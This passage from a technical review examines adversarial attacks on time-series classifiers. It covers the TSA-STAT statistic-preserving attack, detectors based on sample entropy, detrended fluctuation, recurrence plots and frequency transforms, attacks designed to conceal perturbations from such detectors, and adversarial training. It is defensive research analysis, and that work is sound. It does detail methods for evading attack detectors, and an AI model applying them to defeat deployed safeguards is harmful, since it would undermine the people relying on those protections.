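| Trained on attacked images, then fine-tuned with FSU | AutoAttack | 46.8 | 45.4 to 47.1 |

FSU made almost no difference against AutoAttack, which runs four strong attacks in sequence. That test used fine-tuned networks, so it doesn't directly measure the version that did so well against Carlini-Wagner. Wang and colleagues suggest that FSU struggles because AutoAttack includes targeted attacks, and a mean and standard deviation don't capture the direction in which an attack moves the features.

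The large gains from FSU don't establish that shifted statistics caused the original errors. FSU adds noise centred on the attacked value of a statistic instead of restoring the original value, so a shifted mean is as likely to move further away as to move back. In a test with handwritten digits and FGSM, using FSU only during training gave about the same accuracy as not using it at all. Accuracy improved when FSU was also active during the attack and the final prediction. Its randomness may have disrupted the attacker's search or the finished perturbation, regardless of which statistics the perturbation had changed.

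The Carlini-Wagner result is especially open to this explanation. Wang and colleagues ran the attack without the extra margin that would carry an image well past the boundary, so a little noise can push the image back. In some tests, accuracy was slightly higher under this attack than on unaltered images (59.0% compared with 58.8% for one network), so the attack probably failed altogether in those tests.

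The study also leaves open whether the same narrowing occurs in time-series networks. Researchers could check by measuring each channel's mean and standard deviation over time instead of over the pixels of an image.

### A direct test of cause

No published study appears to have restored or matched the statistics of attacked series in order to test whether they cause the errors. The experiment would be simple. For each original series x and successful attack x′, researchers would build two more series:

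- the attacked series with its original statistics restored, μ(x) + σ(x) · (x′ − μ(x′)) / σ(x′)
- the original series with the attacked statistics, μ(x′) + σ(x′) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x)

If the change in mean and standard deviation causes the error, the restored series should get its correct label back and the shifted original should lose it. If the change is only a side effect, both series should keep their labels. The linear classifiers described earlier give one clear case of each. For these classifiers, a positive score means the correct label.

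| Series | Score with 60 positive and 40 negative weights | Score with 100 positive weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Attacked | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Attacked, original statistics restored | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| Original, attacked statistics imposed | 0.28 | −0.20 |

The CERN check resembles the third row, because renormalising removes the same offset and scale. It has no equivalent of the fourth row and no control for attacks that barely succeeded. Researchers could add that control by randomly changing each attacked series by as much as the restoration does, then counting how many series return to their original labels. Running the experiment on networks trained with raw data and on networks trained with normalised data would also show whether networks rely on the mean only when it is informative.

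Testing the role of local statistics requires a different design, because restoring them can also remove most of the attack. Suppose an attack raises the standard deviation of a flat stretch from 0.02 to 0.10. Restoring it means shrinking every deviation in that stretch to a fifth, which shrinks the perturbation almost as much. The correct label might return simply because little of the attack was left. It would be better to add random noise to the original series until each stretch has the same standard deviation as in the attacked series, then check whether the label changes. The random-sign results suggest that it rarely would, but the noise in those tests had the same size everywhere and did not match the attack's changes to each stretch.

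## Can an attack succeed while the summary statistics stay almost fixed?

An attacker can try to fool a classifier while keeping the mean, variance and similar statistics close to their original values. If this works, an attack can succeed without large changes in those statistics. Belkhouja and Doppa designed such an attack, TSA-STAT, short for "time-series attacks via statistical features". Despite its name, it penalises shifts in these statistics and misleads the classifier by changing other properties of the series.

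### How TSA-STAT works

Under the statistical definition introduced earlier, an altered series x′ is adversarial if the classifier gives it a different label from x while every chosen statistic Sᵢ stays within εᵢ of its original value. In a multivariate series, each statistic is calculated separately for each channel, and the channel with the largest change must meet the bound. The definition does not set a limit on the change at any single time step.

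Instead of adding a perturbation directly, the attacker passes each value through a polynomial, here of degree 2:

x′ₜ = a₀,ₜ + a₁,ₜ xₜ + a₂,ₜ xₜ².

Each time step and channel has its own coefficients, so a series of 166 points has 498 of them. The attacker chooses them by minimising the sum of two losses. The classification loss is the targeted Carlini-Wagner function with a margin of 20, so its lowest value is −20. Belkhouja and Doppa chose this margin because narrower ones worked less well on new series and other networks, and wider ones slowed the search.

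The statistical loss is Σᵢ |Sᵢ(x′) − Sᵢ(x)|, the total change in the chosen statistics. PGD can enforce its budget by clipping, but there is no equally simple way to move a series back to the nearest one with acceptable statistics, so TSA-STAT uses a penalty. Both losses have a weight of 1. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Start with random coefficients.
2. Compute the altered series, its logits and its statistics.
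3. Compute the gradient of the total loss with respect to every coefficient, and move the coefficients a small step downhill.
4. Repeat until the total loss is below 0.1. After 5,000 steps, give up and keep the coefficients with the lowest loss.

A universal version runs the same search over many series. It learns one set of polynomial coefficients for each pair of initially predicted label and target class. To attack a new series, the attacker checks its predicted label and applies the matching polynomial, without computing more gradients.

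### Choosing the statistics and the degree

Belkhouja and Doppa started with nine candidate statistics: the mean, standard deviation, median, mode, interquartile range, skewness, kurtosis, root mean square and autocorrelation. Using part of WISDM, a dataset of phone accelerometer readings, they tested how well the search could bring each statistic back to its original value. They dropped the statistics that converged poorly, then tested larger combinations. The final sets contain the mean, standard deviation and root mean square, plus either skewness or kurtosis.

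This procedure selects statistics that are easy to hold fixed, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter most for the class. Autocorrelation was the only candidate that depends on the order of the values, and neither final set includes it.

Fixing the mean and standard deviation also fixes the root mean square, because σ² = RMS² − μ², an identity given in the paper's appendix. The four statistics therefore impose three independent constraints per channel.

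To choose the polynomial's degree, Belkhouja and Doppa compared universal attacks on WISDM. Degree 0, which they equate with adding a fixed perturbation, worked, but degrees 1 and 2 worked better. Higher degrees brought little further gain, so they used degrees 1 and 2 in the main experiments.

### Why a few constraints leave so much room

A small perturbation leaves the mean, standard deviation and skewness almost unchanged if it satisfies three equations:

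Σ δₜ = 0, Σ (xₜ − μ) δₜ = 0, Σ (xₜ − μ)² δₜ = 0.

Each equation removes one dimension from the attacker's choices. For the series 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, three equations leave two of the five dimensions. One allowed perturbation is 0.1, −0.3, 0, 0.3, −0.1, which gives 1.1, 2.7, 4, 5.3, 6.9. The mean stays at 4 and the skewness at 0, while the standard deviation rises from 2 to 2.01. For a series of 166 points, the same three equations leave 163 dimensions.

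Removing three dimensions usually weakens the attack only slightly. If the gradient points in a random direction, those dimensions contain on average 3/166 of its squared length, or 1.8%. Removing them makes the loss rise about 1% less for the same Euclidean budget.

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied a more severe restriction, in which the attacker can use only m randomly chosen dimensions out of d. They proved that the smallest successful perturbation grows by a factor of about √(d/m) for linear classifiers and for others whose class boundaries curve gently. An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions would need a perturbation about 10 times as large, but one who can use 163 of 166 dimensions would need a perturbation only about 1% larger.

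Similarly, in experiments on image classifiers, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) confined PGD to random sets of dimensions and found that its success dropped sharply only when fewer than about 10% remained (*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*). With a maximum-norm budget ε, success depended on ε multiplied by the share of dimensions available, so an attacker who loses three of 166 dimensions can compensate by raising ε from 0.1 to 0.102.

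However, TSA-STAT gives up three specific dimensions, and a classifier might depend on exactly those. Holding the mean fixed would stop every attack on the linear classifier with 100 equal positive weights, even though 99 dimensions remain. It would barely protect the classifier with 60 positive and 40 negative weights. The number of remaining dimensions measures how much room an attacker has, but we need experiments to find out whether real networks are vulnerable to changes in those dimensions.

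### How often the attack succeeds

Belkhouja and Doppa tested TSA-STAT on three small convolutional networks. The white-box target has one convolutional layer with 66 filters. One black-box target has a single layer with 20 filters, and the other has two layers with 100 and 50 filters. For the black-box tests, they reused series made to fool the white-box network, without querying the black-box networks.

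Attack efficiency is the share of altered series that the network classifies with the attacker's chosen label. On WISDM and HAPT, a second set of movement recordings, efficiency was at least 70% in most tests. These included universal attacks, black-box targets and networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means adding attacked series with their original labels to the training data. The attack was less effective on Synthetic Control, and also on Chlorine Concentration, where it was only about as effective as FGSM.

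They also gave the altered series to two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM). The table shows the share of series that received the target label and the share of dimensions left after three constraints per channel. It uses the paper's series lengths, including 30 points for Synthetic Control, although the series in the UCR archive have 60.

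| Dataset | Classes | Channels × time steps | Dimensions left (%) | LSTM (%) | GRU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine Concentration | 3 | 1 × 166 | 98.2 | 39 | 49 |
| Synthetic Control | 6 | 1 × 30 | 90.0 | 80 | 71 |
| CBF | 3 | 1 × 128 | 97.7 | 89 | 87 |
| CricketX | 12 | 1 × 300 | 99.0 | 58 | 56 |
| CricketY | 12 | 1 × 300 | 99.0 | 58 | 53 |
| CricketZ | 12 | 1 × 300 | 99.0 | 57 | 55 |
| HAPT | 12 | 6 × 200 | 98.5 | 37 | 43 |
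| WISDM | 6 | 3 × 200 | 98.5 | 50 | 41 |
| Character Trajectories | 20 | 3 × 182 | 98.4 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

These are high rates for targeted attacks on networks of a different type. When any wrong label counted, success rose to around 80% on most datasets. Character Trajectories was the exception, but Carlini-Wagner attacks also transferred poorly there, with an efficiency of 10% or less. The share of dimensions left doesn't explain the differences, since Synthetic Control has the smallest share but the second-highest success rate on both networks.

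The results for CBF and Synthetic Control are surprising because both were among the datasets most resistant to Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' attacks with a budget of 0.1. However, TSA-STAT has no such budget. For example, flipping a series around its mean preserves the mean, standard deviation, root mean square and kurtosis exactly. On normalised data, the flipped series is a Euclidean distance of 2√T from the original, 20 times as far as an FGSM perturbation with a budget of 0.1.

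This freedom also weakens one of Belkhouja and Doppa's arguments. They reason that if FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner were stronger attacks than TSA-STAT, networks trained on those attacks would resist TSA-STAT, and they found that such networks often didn't. But training with FGSM and PGD budgets below 0.4 is unlikely to make a network resist much larger changes. They don't report the Euclidean or maximum-norm size of TSA-STAT's changes, so we can't tell whether it fooled these networks because it is a stronger attack or because it made larger changes.

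### Did the statistics really stay fixed?

Belkhouja and Doppa show the statistics converging towards their original values on part of WISDM and report similar behaviour on the other datasets, but they don't give numerical values for the bounds εᵢ in the main experiments. The stopping rule doesn't guarantee small changes. The search can stop once the classification loss and the statistical loss add up to less than 0.1, and the classification loss can fall as low as −20. With a classification loss of −5 and a statistical loss of 4, the total is −1, so the search could stop with the statistics far from their original values. A table of each statistic before and after the attack would show how closely the results match the attack's definition.

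FGSM and BIM fooled ResNet on normalised series with only small changes in the mean and standard deviation, so the conclusion for those two statistics doesn't depend on TSA-STAT. For skewness and kurtosis, it depends more on TSA-STAT and the dimension count.

None of this shows that classifiers ignore these statistics. A network may use the mean when it is informative and still have other weaknesses that an attacker can exploit without changing the mean.

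### What the polynomial adds

Belkhouja and Doppa's Theorem 1 states that, under the same statistical bounds, polynomial transformations of degree 1 or higher can produce altered series that additive perturbations can't. Belkhouja's *New Directions in Robust Time-Series Machine Learning* (2024) repeats the theorem and writes the set of series produced by additive perturbations as a strict subset of the set produced by polynomial transformations.

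For a single series, an additive perturbation and the polynomial can produce exactly the same altered series, with the same statistics. The attacker can obtain any series x′ that the polynomial produces by adding δ = x′ − x to the original series x. Conversely, the polynomial reproduces any additive perturbation δ when a₀,ₜ = δₜ, a₁,ₜ = 1 and a₂,ₜ = 0.

The proof in the appendix compares the polynomial with "a constant δ", a perturbation that doesn't depend on the series. The theorem is therefore about universal attacks, and it is correct for them. Suppose two series have the values 1 and 3 at some time step. Adding a constant δ moves both by the same amount, but the polynomial 1 + 0.5x turns them into 1.5 and 2.5, raising one and lowering the other. AAAI's *Tutorial on Advances in Robust Time-Series ML* (2024) likewise presents the polynomial as a way to simplify the search by generalising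 to a universal perturbation. The advantage of degrees 1 and 2 over degree 0 on WISDM also came from universal attacks.

The polynomial can still affect an attack on one series by changing the path of the search. If gₜ is the slope of the loss with respect to x′ₜ, the slope with respect to a₀,ₜ is gₜ, with respect to a₁,ₜ it is gₜxₜ, and with respect to a₂,ₜ it is gₜxₜ². A gradient step of size η on all three coefficients therefore moves the altered value by

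−η gₜ (1 + xₜ² + xₜ⁴).

This is ordinary gradient descent with larger steps where the original value is far from zero. On a normalised series, a point two standard deviations from the mean moves 21 times as far as a point at the mean with the same gradient. The search may therefore settle on a different altered series, but an additive attack could reach that series too.

### Equal statistics don't guarantee the same class

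All of TSA-STAT's statistics ignore order, so an attacker can rearrange a series without changing any of them. In the cylinder-bell-funnel (CBF) dataset, a bell rises gradually and then drops, while a funnel jumps up and then declines gradually. Reversing a bell produces a funnel with the same mean, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and root mean square. In Synthetic Control, reversing a series with a rising trend produces one with a falling trend, which is a different class.

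A network that labels the reversed bell as a funnel is correct, but the attack still counts as a success under TSA-STAT's definition. Belkhouja and Doppa don't report whether their search produces changes like this. The high success rates on CBF and Synthetic Control could therefore include some series whose true class has changed. Finding out how many would require a check by people or another reliable classifier.

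Their objection to norm bounds also applies to statistical bounds. In the Chlorine Concentration dataset, they found series from different classes no more than 0.3 apart in Euclidean distance, about the size of an average FGSM perturbation. Two series of 166 points this close can differ by at most 0.3/√166 ≈ 0.023 in mean, standard deviation or root mean square. Bounds on these three statistics can't separate the two classes either, unless the bounds are tighter than 0.023.

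Belkhouja and Doppa offer indirect evidence that series altered by TSA-STAT usually keep their true classes. If an altered series has changed class, training a network on it with its original label should lower the network's accuracy on unaltered data. Training on FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner series did lower that accuracy, FGSM most of all. Training on TSA-STAT series didn't lower it overall, and raised it on some datasets. The white-box network's accuracy on Synthetic Control rose from 90% to 97%, and the two-layer network's accuracy on Chlorine Concentration rose from 83% to 96%.

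Belkhouja reports that, in separate experiments on WISDM, training on FGSM and PGD series reduced a network's accuracy from 93% to 78%. Such losses could come from wrong labels or from the difficulty of fitting many hard examples with a small network. The gains from TSA-STAT could come simply from more varied training data. They make widespread mislabelling less likely on the datasets where accuracy rose, but they don't establish the class of any particular altered series.

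### Holding local variation steady

TSA-STAT can roughen a smooth stretch without penalty if changes elsewhere in the series offset the effect on the summary statistics. *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that discourages this. It measures the standard deviation σₜ in a five-point window at each time step and penalises changes larger than ε σₜ/σₘₐₓ, where σₘₐₓ is the largest windowed standard deviation in the series. The threshold is therefore lower in smoother stretches. The attack also confines its changes to intervals where the gradient is large.

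Kim and colleagues compared this attack with BIM using sample entropy. This measures how unpredictable a series is by checking whether similar short stretches remain similar when extended by one point. Unlike the statistics in TSA-STAT, it depends on the order of the points. In one example, BIM changed every point and raised the sample entropy from 0.08 to 0.30. The new attack fooled the same convolutional network by changing five points and left the sample entropy at 0.08. On most datasets they examined, it kept sample entropy closer to the original values than the other attacks did.

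## Can feature-based detectors catch attacked series?

A feature-based detector computes a few statistics from each incoming series and uses them to judge whether someone has altered it. The classifier stays the same, and the system can refuse to label any series the detector flags. The statistics are useful if an attack changes them by more than they normally vary between clean series.

Attacks are hard to detect from the mean and standard deviation of the whole series. On normalised data, renormalising the altered series removes any shift in these values, and on raw data the shifts are too small to distinguish from natural differences between series. Researchers have therefore used measures that depend on the order of the values, which can detect the jaggedness that gradient attacks tend to add.

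### Two measures of irregularity

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data* (Abdu-Aguye et al., 2020) describes an early detector based on two statistical features, sample entropy and detrended fluctuation analysis.

Researchers developed sample entropy for physiological recordings and later applied it in fields such as economics and Earth science, as Delgado-Bonal and Marshak (2019) note in *Approximate Entropy and Sample Entropy*. The formula is

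SE = −log(A / B).

B is the number of pairs of short stretches that match, and A is the number that still match when both stretches are extended by one point. Two stretches match if their corresponding values all differ by less than a tolerance r. *A Study of R-R Interval Transition Matrix Features for Machine Learning Algorithms*, which analyses the intervals between heartbeats, uses stretches of two points and a tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations. A/B estimates the probability that two matching stretches will also match at the next point.

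The series 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has six two-point stretches that are followed by another point. Three are 0, 1 and three are 1, 0, which makes six matching pairs. All six pairs still match when the stretches are extended to three points, so the sample entropy is −log(6/6) = 0. If the sixth value is raised to 1.2, it no longer matches the other peaks, because the tolerance is about 0.11. Only two pairs of two-point stretches then match, and only one of those pairs still matches at three points. The sample entropy rises to −log(1/2), or about 0.69.

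The tolerance also affects how small an attack the measure can detect. An attack with budget ε changes the difference between any two values by at most 2ε. On normalised data the usual tolerance is 0.2, so a budget of 0.1 is just large enough to push two almost identical values outside the tolerance. A budget of 0.01 can change whether two values match only if their difference was already within 0.02 of the tolerance.

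Detrended fluctuation analysis measures how far a series strays from its local trends:

1. Subtract the mean from every value and keep a running total, yₜ = Σᵢ≤ₜ (xᵢ − x̄).
2. Cut the running total into windows of w points and fit a straight line to each window. Call the fitted values ŷₜ.
3. Compute the typical distance from the lines, F(w) = √( Σ (yₜ − ŷₜ)² / T ).

The table applies this to a simple step, with windows of three points. Both altered versions move every point by exactly 0.1.

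| Series | Running total | F(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | −0.5, −1, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0 | 0 |
| Jagged change: 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 | −0.4, −1, −1.4, −1, −0.4, 0 | 0.047 |
| Slow change: 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.4, −0.8, −1.2, −0.8, −0.4, 0 | 0 |

The jagged change bends the running total within each window, so no straight line can fit it. The slow change only alters the slope, which the fitted line removes. A detector that uses F(3) would therefore miss a perturbation that stays constant for long enough, even if it uses the full budget.

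### A boundary around the clean series

The detector treats each clean training series as a point whose coordinates are its feature values. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of these points, and the detector flags any new series that falls outside. Training needs no attacked series, so the defender doesn't have to know which attack to expect. But the detector flags unusual series in general, so a faulty sensor or a rare heart condition could also trigger it.

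*Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers* (Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, 2023) describes how the 2020 detector was set up. Its contamination setting was 0.1, which leaves about a tenth of the training points outside the boundary. The tests used the series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had altered with FGSM and BIM to fool ResNet. Two of the tests mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked series, and a third used one clean series for every two attacked ones.

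These choices limit the accuracy the detector can reach. If it flags a tenth of new clean series and every attacked one, it scores 95% on the equal mixtures and 96.7% on the third test. A detector that flags everything would score 50% and 66.7%.

Abdu-Aguye and colleagues report 97% accuracy on their best dataset, but typical accuracy was lower. The method couldn't be used on 13 of the archive's 85 datasets because it produced degenerate feature values. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar don't explain these failures. Sample entropy is one possible source, because it becomes infinite when no pair of longer stretches matches, and undefined when no shorter pair matches either. This is most likely in short series, which contain few pairs to compare.

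### Turning a series into a picture

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar's own detector works on all 85 datasets. It first converts a series into a recurrence plot, a square grid whose cell in row t and column u holds the distance |xₜ − xᵤ|. A flat stretch produces a block of zeros. If an attack adds 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 to that stretch, the block becomes a checkerboard of 0s and 0.2s.

Two standard image operations, opening and closing, separate this fine pattern from the larger shapes in the grid. Opening replaces each cell with the smallest value in its neighbourhood, then does the same with the largest value, which erases small bright spots. Closing applies these steps in the opposite order and fills small dark spots. With a three-by-three neighbourhood, opening turns the checkerboard into all 0s, and closing turns it into all 0.2s. Neither operation changes the block of zeros from the clean stretch.

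The detector keeps the original grid, the opened grid and the closed grid. In each one, it subtracts the local mean μ from every cell and divides by the local standard deviation σ plus one:

(R − μ) / (σ + 1).

The detector then fits a flexible version of the bell curve to the resulting values and records two parameters, which the paper calls the mean and the variance. The three grids give six features in total, and a one-class support vector machine learns their normal range. These features are simple statistics, but the detector computes them from a picture in which a jagged perturbation is visible even if it leaves the mean of the series unchanged.

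The tests covered FGSM, BIM, PGD and the momentum iterative method (MIM), a variant of BIM that carries part of each step's direction over to the next. All four attacks had a budget of 0.1. The new detector ranked significantly above both the 2020 detector and random guessing. On average, it computed its features 3.65 times as fast as the 2020 detector. It was slower on the longest series because its grid grows with the square of the series length.

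Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar report these results as ranks across datasets. Ranks show that the new detector is better than the old one, but not how many attacks it catches or how many clean series it wrongly flags. They also don't say how they ranked the detectors on the 13 datasets where the older one failed. Counting those as automatic wins would enlarge the new detector's lead.

They also checked whether the features can distinguish attacks from ordinary noise. They added random noise, typically a tenth the size of the signal, to clean series from two datasets and plotted the features in two dimensions. The noisy series formed a group separate from both the clean and the attacked series. This shows that the features can distinguish noise from attacks, but the detector as built may not do so. A one-class model learns only where clean series lie, so it could flag noisy series as attacks because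 they are far from the clean ones.

All these tests assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar left informed attackers and the Carlini-Wagner attack for future work. Abdu-Aguye's doctoral thesis, *On Defensive Mechanisms against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Timeseries Classification* (2025), gives the limitations of detection as the reason for next developing a method that repairs attacked series.

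### Looking for unusual frequencies

*ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) looks for attacks in the frequencies that make up a series. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes a whole series as a sum of waves, and the wavelet transform, which uses short waves and so can also locate a brief disturbance. For each transform, the detector learns how much clean training series normally deviate and flags a series whose deviation is unusually large.

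ReLATE+ uses these flags to assess a whole dataset. It computes the share of series that each transform flags and keeps the larger share. It labels the dataset clean if that share is below 13%, fully attacked if it is above 87%, and partly attacked if it is in between. If it finds an attack, it estimates the type and uses that estimate to choose a suitable classifier.

Kocal and colleagues tested ReLATE+ on six multivariate datasets, most of them recordings of human movement, using seven attacks. It correctly labelled 40 of the 42 dataset-attack combinations as fully attacked. Both errors involved DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. ReLATE+ flagged only 15.6% of the DeepFool series in NATOPS (arm signals for directing aircraft) and 54.2% of those in Cricket (umpires' signals), so it labelled both datasets partly attacked.

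When the attacks affected only some of the data, ReLATE+ estimated the affected share to the nearest 20%. It was right in 26 of 30 cases, according to the paper's table. It also sorted the attacks into two groups, one for FGSM, BIM and similar gradient methods and the other for DeepFool, ElasticNet and Boundary Attack. It chose the right group 88.7% of the time.

Labelling a dataset is easier than labelling a single series, because a few mistakes don't change the dataset's label. In two of the six clean datasets, ReLATE+ flagged 12.2% of the series, just below the 13% limit, so it labelled both datasets correctly. But someone using it to screen individual series from those datasets would reject about one clean series in eight. Kocal and colleagues chose the 13% limit using validation data from the same six datasets, so it may work less well on other datasets.

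ReLATE+ wrongly labelled one clean dataset, BasicMotions, as fully attacked. The Fourier test flagged every clean series in it, but none of the series altered by BIM, DeepFool, AutoPGD or ElasticNet. Because ReLATE+ keeps the larger of the shares flagged by the Fourier and wavelet tests, the Fourier test's false alarms overrode the correct wavelet result.

Detection depends heavily on the size of the perturbation. The table shows the average share of attacked series that each transform flagged. The ranges cover FGSM, BIM, MIM and AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

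| Budget ε | Fourier (%) | Wavelet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53.5 to 58.4 | 42.7 to 44.9 |
| 0.1 | 81.8 to 83.9 | 90.3 to 92.7 |
| 0.2 | 83.3 | 99.3 to 100 |

The Fourier result stops improving at 83.3% (five of the six datasets) because the test fails on BasicMotions at every budget. At a budget of 0.01, both transforms miss roughly half of the attacked series. Kocal and colleagues don't report how many labels such small perturbations change, so it isn't clear how much effectiveness an attacker would lose by using them.

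### Where standard attacks leave traces

Kim and colleagues examined why detectors catch FGSM and BIM so easily. In one series, they compared the windowed standard deviation before and after a BIM attack. In a stretch where the values ranged from 0 to 1, the ratio of the new figure to the old one stayed below 5. In a nearly flat stretch, it was above 5 at almost every step, since the same ±0.1 is large compared with what was there before. (The printed formula has no square root, so these may be ratios of variances, in which case the standard deviation rose by a smaller factor.)

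Sample entropy also rose, most when Kim and colleagues computed it with short stretches. They then tried two ways to reduce the trace in the same series. One used an evolutionary search to remove every unnecessary change BIM had made. The other was SparseFool, an attack that changes as few points as possible but can change each one by a large amount.

| Version of the series | Points changed (%) | Sample entropy | Detrended fluctuation | Flagged |
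|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | – |
| BIM | 100 | 0.30 | 0.11 | Yes |
| BIM, unneeded changes removed | 51 | 0.29 | 0.09 | Yes |
| SparseFool | 3 | 0.08 | 0.12 | Yes |

Removing half of BIM's changes hardly lowered the sample entropy, because the remaining changes still disrupted the repeating patterns. SparseFool did not change the sample entropy, but its few large spikes raised the detrended fluctuation. A detector that uses both measures is therefore harder to evade than one that uses either alone. On five datasets, the detectors had accuracies of 0.77 to 0.95 against these two attacks.

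Kim and colleagues gave their detectors more information than the 2020 detector had. They computed both measures with windows of 3, 5, 7 and 9 points and trained ordinary support vector machines on clean and attacked series together. They attacked a fully connected network, a convolutional network and an LSTM. The table gives the detectors' average accuracy, where guessing would score 0.5. The last row shows the results for the attack described earlier, which Kim and colleagues designed to preserve local trends.

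| Attack | Fully connected | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| BIM | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Trend-preserving attack | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

These averages cover 55 datasets that Kim and colleagues selected because detection there was better than chance, so the averages for the whole archive would probably be lower. The results for BIM still compare well with the 62% that Pialla and colleagues obtained from a network trained to recognise BIM in the raw series, although the two studies used different datasets and attacked different classifiers. Two well-chosen measures may be easier to learn from than hundreds of raw values, especially when the training set is small.

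Detection accuracy varied widely between datasets. It was at least 0.98 on OliveOil's smooth spectra for both standard attacks on all three networks, but never exceeded 0.53 on PigArtPressure's blood pressure recordings. Detectors also worked on some noisy data, reaching 0.99 on FordA's engine noise for FGSM attacks on the convolutional network and the LSTM. Sample entropy and detrended fluctuation analysis can pick up regular structure in data that looks like noise to a person.

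Accuracy also combines two kinds of error, false alarms and missed attacks. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of clean series, an accuracy of 0.87 means it catches 84% of attacks, and an accuracy of 0.62 means it catches only 34%. Kim and colleagues don't report the two errors separately, and how much false alarms matter depends on how rare attacks are.

### Attacks that avoid the traces

The trend-preserving attack keeps flat stretches almost flat and changes only the intervals that matter most to the classifier. In the single series described above, it changed neither the sample entropy nor the detrended fluctuation, which stayed at 0.08, and the detector missed the attack.

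Kim and colleagues then tested the attacks against a classifier protected by a detector. They trained the detector on series from all three attacks, including the trend-preserving one. The table shows the average success rates on similarly selected datasets.

| Attack | Fully connected (%) | Convolutional (%) | LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| BIM | 7.2 | 16.2 | 15.3 |
| Trend-preserving attack | 41.2 | 52.9 | 44.4 |

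The detector caught most of the standard attacks but was far less effective against an attack designed to preserve the features it measures. Training it on examples of that attack wasn't enough, because any boundary will have difficulty separating altered series from clean ones when their feature values are nearly the same.

The paper defines the success rate in two different ways. According to the text, an attack succeeds if the series gets past the detector and fools the classifier, so the rate is a share of all attacked series. The printed formula divides by only the series that got past the detector. If 20 of 100 attacked series get past the detector and 15 of those fool the classifier, the success rate is 15% by the text and 75% by the formula. The low figures for FGSM fit the text better, since there is no obvious reason why FGSM series that escape detection should almost never fool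 the classifier.

Both definitions also count series that the classifier would have misclassified without an attack. On InsectEPGRegularTrain, a dataset of insect feeding voltages, all three attacks have the same success rate against each network: 44.71% for the fully connected network, 20% for the convolutional one and 0% for the LSTM. These figures probably reflect the networks' ordinary errors. Ordinary errors can't explain the large gap between attacks on the other datasets, because they would raise the success rate of every attack.

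Most of the reduction in detection came from changing fewer points. When Kim and colleagues only restricted BIM to sensitive intervals, average detection accuracy fell from 0.78–0.87 to 0.63–0.65. When they only penalized changes in flat stretches, it fell to 0.66–0.69. Doing both lowered it just 0.01 or 0.02 further than the interval restriction alone. BlackTreeS, which also changes few positions, escaped detection by an autoencoder far more often than AutoZOOM did.

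Without a detector, the trend-preserving attack fooled the networks about as often as BIM, so avoiding detection barely lowered its success rate. If BIM succeeded because it raised the sample entropy or roughened flat stretches, an attack that mostly avoids these changes should be much weaker. The rise in both measures therefore looks like a by-product of BIM's method and not the reason it works. This is why a detector can do well on FGSM and BIM and still fail on another attack that is just as effective against the classifier.

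The trend-preserving attack doesn't use the detector's output. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can search for changes that mislead both the classifier and the detector. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) tested this on six UCR datasets with four types of network, using neural networks as detectors, in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*. They scored each model by its F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The table gives one minus this score, so higher values mean more errors.

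| Attack | Classifier's errors | Detector's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| SGM (smoothed perturbations) | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| Concealed attack, losses added | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| Concealed attack, harmonic mean of losses | 0.819 | 0.800 |

The harmonic version lost only about 0.04 of the plain attack's effect on the classifier, while the detector's error score more than tripled. Both concealed versions also did better than SGM on both measures. However, Sokerin and colleagues chose the best attack settings for each combination of network and dataset, which makes the averages somewhat optimistic. They also scored each attack on the same detector it was designed to evade, so the results don't show whether it would evade a different one.

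A detector based on sample entropy would be harder to attack with gradients than one based on detrended fluctuation, which has a usable gradient almost everywhere. Sample entropy depends on counts of matching pairs, which a tiny change to the series usually leaves the same, so its gradient is of little use to the attacker. But Kim and colleagues' results show that an attacker can evade both measures without computing either gradient.

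Hiding the attack from the detector worked poorly with SimBA, a black-box attack that changes randomly chosen points and keeps the changes that lower the true class's probability. Sokerin and colleagues suggest that SimBA's random changes had no clear pattern for the detector to learn, so the attacker got little useful guidance from it on how to hide them. If they are right, this failure doesn't help the defender much, because a detector that can't learn an attack's pattern can't reliably catch the attack either.

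## Which defences make the classifier itself harder to fool?

A detector leaves the classifier as vulnerable as before, so any attack that evades the detector still works. A defender can instead retrain the classifier, disturb or filter its input, or choose a different kind of classifier. Several of these defences raise accuracy under attack, but some reported gains come from tests in which the attacks probably weren't at full strength.

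### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training series. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done their worst to each series:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the defender approximates it with an attack, usually PGD:

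1. Take a batch of training series.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD to find a damaging perturbation for each series.
3. Keep the perturbations fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered series, using their original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, computing new perturbations because the weights have changed.

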